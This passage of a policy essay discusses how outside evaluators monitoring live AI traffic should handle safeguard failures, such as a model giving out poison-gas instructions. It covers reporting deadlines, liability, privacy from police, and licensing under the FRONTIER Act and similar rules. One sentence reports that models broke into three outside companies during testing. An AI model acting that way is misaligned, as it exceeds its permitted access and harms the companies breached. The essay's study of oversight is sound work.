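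The evaluator has to read some of the flagged conversations to decide whether the alarm is real. If it reads 60 of 400 at random and 45 contain usable instructions, the true number is probably between 260 and 340. A chemist should check that the instructions would work, and someone should count the accounts, because one persistent user could have produced most of the conversations. An evaluator who sees only counts can't do any of this, and the developer can easily dismiss an unconfirmed alarm. But an evaluator with unlimited access might read these users' other conversations to find out who they are. A contract could limit the evaluator to a fixed number of conversations per alarm, all on the subject of the alarm.

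The evaluator should tell the developer as soon as it has read enough to be worried, without waiting for the chemist. The contract should name someone on duty who can change the model's safeguards. If the evaluator's only contact is an account manager, the warning may sit unread, as the warning emails did at Knight Capital. The developer should decide on the fix, because the evaluator might demand a filter that blocks every question about toxic gases, including one from someone who has just accidentally mixed two cleaning products.

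The developer and the evaluator should agree on deadlines before any alarm occurs. Without a deadline, the developer can keep saying it is working on the problem, while an evaluator free to set any deadline might force a rushed change that breaks something else. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, but only 7 if attackers are already using it. If a model gives out the instructions 300 times a day, the developer should have a day or two to fix it.

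The ordinary timetable in the FRONTIER Act would be much too slow for this case. An evaluator who decides that its last favourable report no longer holds must tell the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, within 7 days. The developer then has 21 days to send the department a formal response, along with the evaluator's opinion of that response. If both took all the time allowed, the model could give out the instructions another 8,400 times.

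### When the regulator should hear of it

Under the bill's faster route, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. But the risk from 300 people who could each poison a few others might not qualify, because the poisonings might never amount to a single incident with more than 50 victims. The bill also excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, which may include the information about the gas.

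The duties already in force mostly begin after somebody gets hurt. Under the EU's Code, for example, a developer has 10 days to report a death that its model may have contributed to. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's, since it includes losing control of a model even if nobody is injured. The Hugging Face attack might therefore have been reportable within 72 hours. The gas instructions probably wouldn't be, because the developer hasn't lost control of the model and no catastrophe has happened.

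A better trigger would count confirmed failures, such as 100 conversations in a day in which the model gave usable instructions for a lethal poison. The evaluator could then notify the regulator before anyone died. The trigger would need a fixed threshold, because an evaluator free to report every suspicion could swamp the regulator with false alarms, and the developer would become warier of showing the evaluator anything.

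The contract's confidentiality clause also has to allow the report. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, but it doesn't protect outside evaluators. An evaluator who reports a developer without permission could lose access and be sued for breach of contract.

### Publishing the finding and stopping the model

If the deadline passes without a fix, the evaluator should be free to tell the public. A developer with broad redaction rights could block that disclosure. An evaluator who publishes too early, or in too much detail, could teach the dangerous wording to thousands more people. To avoid this, the evaluator can withhold the wording and announce that the safeguard has failed, how often it has failed, and what the developer has done about it. That would be enough for a school or a hospital to decide whether to keep using the model.

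The developer can usually stop the harm fastest, by blocking the subject, restoring an earlier version or withdrawing the model. If it refuses, a government may have to act. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and fine it for refusing, but SB 53 gives California no power to suspend one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a provisional suspension of up to 45 days, then a final, renewable one of 90 days. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. The order could cover a single use, so the Secretary could stop the model from answering questions about gases while the pharmacy's assistant kept running.

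An evaluator that finds a danger should be able to require someone else to decide within a day whether to shut the model down, and to give reasons for the decision. The evaluator should not be able to shut it down itself, because hospitals and businesses rely on these models and one wrong judgement could cut off millions of users. Someone who wanted to damage the developer could even stage a few hundred bad conversations to trigger a shutdown. But if the evaluator can't take the question to a regulator, the decision is left to the developer, which loses money by stopping.

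### A user in danger

While reading the 60 conversations, the evaluator may find one in which a user says they plan to use the gas on themselves that night. The evaluator has to act on this before reading the other 59. If the developer has removed the names, the evaluator doesn't know who the user is, so it has to alert the developer, which can reply in the chat and may know how to reach the user.

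Little law covers what the evaluator owes this person. Since the *Tarasoff* case in 1976, California has required therapists to take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient threatens. That duty comes from the relationship between therapist and patient, and an evaluator has no relationship with the user. A contract could still require evaluators to pass on any threat to life that a staff member reads, but it shouldn't hold them responsible for conversations that nobody has read.

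Deciding when to call the police is harder. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a user in British Columbia over violent content, but it didn't tell the police because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI later loosened its rules for contacting the police. A lower threshold may prevent some attacks, but it will also send officers to the homes of novelists and of people who were only venting. The developer should decide whether to call, since it can see the rest of the user's conversations and the evaluator shouldn't have that access.

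### Liability for a missed warning

An evaluator who overlooks a danger could face a lawsuit. American courts sometimes hold a company liable if it takes on a job that protects other people and does it carelessly, even if it has no contract with those people.

A European case suggests how this might work for evaluators. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality controls. The EU's top court ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine the implants, but had to act once evidence suggested a problem. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV negligent.

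Under a rule like that, live access makes an evaluator more vulnerable to lawsuits. An evaluator who tests a model twice a year has little evidence of daily failures, but one with a 1 per cent stream of the pharmacy's traffic would receive records of about six dangerous doses a day after the faulty update. A parent's lawyer could ask why it did nothing, so a cautious evaluator might decline the stream.

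The FRONTIER Act deals with the problem by making licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. The only exception is death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would make it easier to attract evaluators but would remove much of the legal pressure on them to be careful. The government could revoke the licence of an evaluator whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The immunity wouldn't cover the pharmacy's wrong doses, because they aren't a catastrophe under the bill.

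### Keeping the police out of the feed

An evaluator looking for misuse will sometimes find criminals. If it reported them, the police could learn what people had told a chatbot without a warrant. Police and prosecutors would then have reason to want evaluators to search for more kinds of crime, and a safety programme could gradually become a surveillance programme.

Requiring evaluators to report crimes might not even help prosecutors win cases. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a private nonprofit, which receives reports of child abuse images under US law, had acted as part of the government or as its agent when it opened a user's email without a warrant. A court could say the same of an evaluator whom the law orders to read conversations and report crimes.

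The July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't rule out this danger. Evaluators and developers would have to keep the materials behind each assessment for at least five years and show them to the Attorney General on request. If those materials included conversations, federal prosecutors might get them without a warrant. The bill lets developers remove personal information from published reports, but it doesn't exempt users' conversations from the Attorney General's requests.

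Congress could add an exemption and ban the use of the materials against users. Evaluators can also protect people by reporting what the model did rather than who asked, and by leaving the conversations on the developer's computers. Police who wanted a particular user's messages would then have to take a warrant to the developer, as they do now.

### Contracts, licensed evaluators or the government

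Supporters of voluntary contracts can point to their speed. Anthropic had METR's staff in its offices about a month after promising embedded evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence is issued to hire an evaluator. Contracts can also change as people learn which kinds of access are useful. The Trump administration prefers this approach, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), and Trump has called the Accord morally binding.

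But a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the Accord's message as "police yourselves". Freedman and Hadfield (2026) object in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about this summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only when it reviewed its records months later. These incidents happened during testing, but a company could keep a failure in customer traffic secret just as easily.

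Freedman and Hadfield want licensed private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. They argue that licensing would create a market for people who can check AI systems, most of whom now work for the developers, and would give insurers a trusted basis for pricing the risks. Fathom, the advocacy group that Freedman runs, adds that competing evaluators could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke the licences of any whose work failed.

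However, each developer would choose and pay its own evaluator, as the factories in Gujarat did. Losing a licence is a weak threat when catastrophes are rare. If lax checking left a developer with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, its evaluator would still have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through five years without one. The bill partly addresses this by letting the government order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an evaluator's findings. If the government did this often and at random, it could catch a lenient evaluator long before a disaster.

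Direct government access avoids the problem of payment. A government can also compare a model's answers with secret intelligence about weapons and order a company to stop. The US government already has part of this role. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that a voluntary framework should set the rules for official access to models up to 30 days before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

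Critics doubt that officials would be independent or open enough. Hatheway argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) that a review designed with the industry and staffed by intelligence agencies would look mainly at national security and neglect subjects such as privacy. The White House didn't plan to publish its framework, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) replied that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. These objections become much more serious if officials can read conversations as well as test models, because a live feed could let the government find out who had asked a chatbot about a protest, an abortion or a visa.

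There is a much stronger case for giving government power over the developer than for giving it access to users' messages. A regulator could choose the evaluators, set their terms, receive the counts they report and suspend a model without reading anyone's messages. Licensed private evaluators could do the small amount of reading those decisions require.
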